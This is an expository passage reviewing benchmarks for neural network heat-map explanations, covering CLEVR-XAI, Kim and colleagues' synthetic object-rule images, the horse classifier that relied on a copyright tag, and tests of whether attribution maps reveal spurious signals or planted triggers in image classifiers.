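*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes. Each scene contains 3 to 10 objects of varying shape, size, colour and material on a grey surface. A question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" determines which object matters, so different questions about one scene should give different maps.

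The benchmark has 10,000 scenes, 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 100,000 complex questions, which may involve comparisons, counting or spatial relations. The relevant objects are less obvious for complex questions, so Arras and colleagues made several versions of the known answer. The strictest includes only objects that the question singles out, such as the grey cube in "How many objects are left from the grey cube?".

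The network had 12 layers and answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. For each map, Arras and colleagues computed two measures:

```
mass accuracy = (relevance on the right objects) / (all relevance)
rank accuracy = (top K pixels that lie on the right objects) / K
```

K is the number of pixels that the right objects cover. These are the averages for correctly answered questions, using the strictest known answer and leaving out counting:

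| Method | Simple: mass | Simple: rank | Complex: mass | Complex: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Among the methods that existed in 2015, LRP ranked first, followed by guided backpropagation, the gradient and deconvolution, on both simple and harder questions. This result conflicts with the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, which guided backpropagation failed and GradCAM passed, because GradCAM had a mass accuracy of only 0.09 on the simple questions here. But the tests measure different things, since a map can mark the right object without depending on the answer, as Sixt and Landgraf found in a similar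 network.

LRP's lead also depends on the choice of rule. Arras and colleagues tried several versions of every method and reported the one that scored best on the simple questions. The best version of LRP used the z-plus rule in the hidden layers and the z^B rule for the pixels. LRP with the epsilon rule in all layers did very poorly. Someone explaining a real classifier has no such score to help them choose a rule.

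Integrated gradients had a mass accuracy of 0.71 with an average colour as the baseline, but only 0.27 with black. The scenes have a grey background, so an average-coloured baseline gives the background almost no importance, regardless of the network. This probably accounts for much of the difference, and the average colour would not have the same advantage on a photograph with a varied background.

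The network may not have used the objects that a person would use. To check this, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, since the answer can only come from the object itself. LRP's mass accuracy on these questions was 0.87, about the same as before. That supports the known answer, but the network also has to find the right object, and it may do so partly by comparing it with the others. Some relevance on other objects could therefore be correct.

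### Networks that rely on several objects

Kim and colleagues controlled the network's reasoning more directly. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels with a black background and contain up to three white objects in random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. A rule determines the label. In the two simple settings, the label depends on one object, such as whether the large box is present. In the five complex settings it depends on several. One of these rules is:

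| Large box | Small box | Letter | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Any or none | 1 |
| Present | Absent | Any or none | 0 |
| Absent | Any | A | 0 |
| Absent | Any | B | 1 |

Each network was trained on one rule and tested on new images of every combination of objects. It was at least 90% accurate on each combination and usually close to 100%. Comparing images made to differ in only one object could also show which objects changed the prediction.

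They then measured how much of each map's total importance fell on the objects that mattered, and counted more than half as a success. In the simple settings, most methods averaged more than half, but gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. Every method did worse in the complex settings. LRP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT only just reached the threshold on average, and the four weak methods remained below it.

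Some clear failures do not show up in the averages. When an image contains the large box and a B but no small box, the rule in the table gives the label 0 because of the large box, and the letter makes no difference. Most methods still gave the letter more importance than the box, possibly because the network first computes evidence from the letter and then cancels it when the large box is present. The letter would then resemble a suppressor, and a map of contributions might include it for the same reason that LRP includes x2.

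LRP was ahead of the other 2015 methods in both benchmarks, but some methods did much better in one than in the other. The epsilon rule was among the better methods here but very poor on the grey scenes, while guided backpropagation did fairly well on the grey scenes and failed here. The black background is a likely cause of these differences, because gradient times input and the epsilon rule assign black pixels scores close to zero. The four methods that failed here do not multiply by the pixel values, so any noise on the background worsens their results.

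Kim and colleagues also replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Each method's worst results then fell further, and none came near the threshold even when the label depended on one object. White shapes on black look much like MNIST digits, so this is fairly direct evidence that success on such images does not always carry over to photographs. Kim and colleagues also found the same drop from simple to complex rules with two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG-16.

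### A horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

In 2016 Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to compare a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that describes a photograph by the statistics of small patches, about 69,000 per image on average.

They used a version of the perturbation test to choose the LRP rule for the Fisher vector classifier. They replaced the descriptions of the most relevant patches with typical ones drawn at random, instead of painting over pixels. This kept the altered data realistic. They did this five times for each of 5,774 correct predictions, and the epsilon rule with an epsilon of 100 did best. The choice did not depend on whether the maps marked objects, so it did not favour maps that made the classifier look sensible.

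The maps for "horse" often marked a copyright tag in a corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the data set had one. The classifier had learned to treat the tag as evidence for a horse, and its test accuracy did not reveal this because the test photographs contained the tag too. The neural network's maps marked the horse itself.

Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had confirmed this by altering images. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. This is strong evidence because they used the heat map only to form the hypothesis, and the test doesn't depend on LRP being right.

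Both sides of the suppressor debate also agree about the tag, since it is associated with the label and the classifier uses it. But the tag was unusually easy to recognise in a heat map, because it was small and visible, always looked much the same, and sat in a corner where nobody would expect a horse. We can't estimate from this one success how many flaws heat maps miss.

The 2019 work also grouped the maps for a whole class by similarity, to depend less on somebody noticing an odd one. A person could then inspect a few groups instead of every image. The photographs with the tag formed groups of their own.

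### Flaws that the user does not suspect

In 2022 Adebayo and a different group of colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a flaw that the user doesn't already know about. They added artificial signals to training images and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on those signals. They then tested three kinds of explanation, including heat maps.

None of the three was effective when the user did not know what to look for, and they did especially poorly on signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. This is understandable for heat maps, which show where the evidence is but not what it is. A map that marks the background could mean that the network relies on grass, colour or blur. The heat maps also gave false alarms, suggesting that a network relied on an artificial signal when it did not.

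Casper and his coauthors ran a related benchmark in 2023. They planted triggers in a network, which are small patterns that make it give a chosen wrong answer. A map for an image with a trigger should mark the trigger. They tested 16 methods from a standard software library by measuring the average absolute difference between each method's map and a correct map, which is 1 at the trigger's pixels and 0 elsewhere.

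Most methods usually did better than an edge detector, but all except occlusion almost always did worse than a map with 0 at every pixel.

The measure is hard on maps with low values spread over the whole image. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels and the trigger covers 20. The total differences are:

| Map | Total difference |
|---|---|
| Blank | 20 |
| 1 at one trigger pixel, 0 elsewhere | 19 |
| 1 at every trigger pixel, 0.05 elsewhere | 49 |

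The last map would show anyone where the trigger is, yet it scores much worse than the blank one. Casper concedes that a map can be informative without beating the blank map, but points out that marking a single correct pixel is enough to beat it. The result is good evidence that most of these maps assign a lot of importance to the wrong pixels, but weaker evidence that a person using them would miss the trigger.

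Casper also knew of no study that compared heat maps with simply looking at how a network handles test examples. The horse classifier would have been a good subject for that comparison. Someone who sorted the photographs by their "horse" score might have noticed the tag without a heat map, or might have looked only at the horses and missed it.
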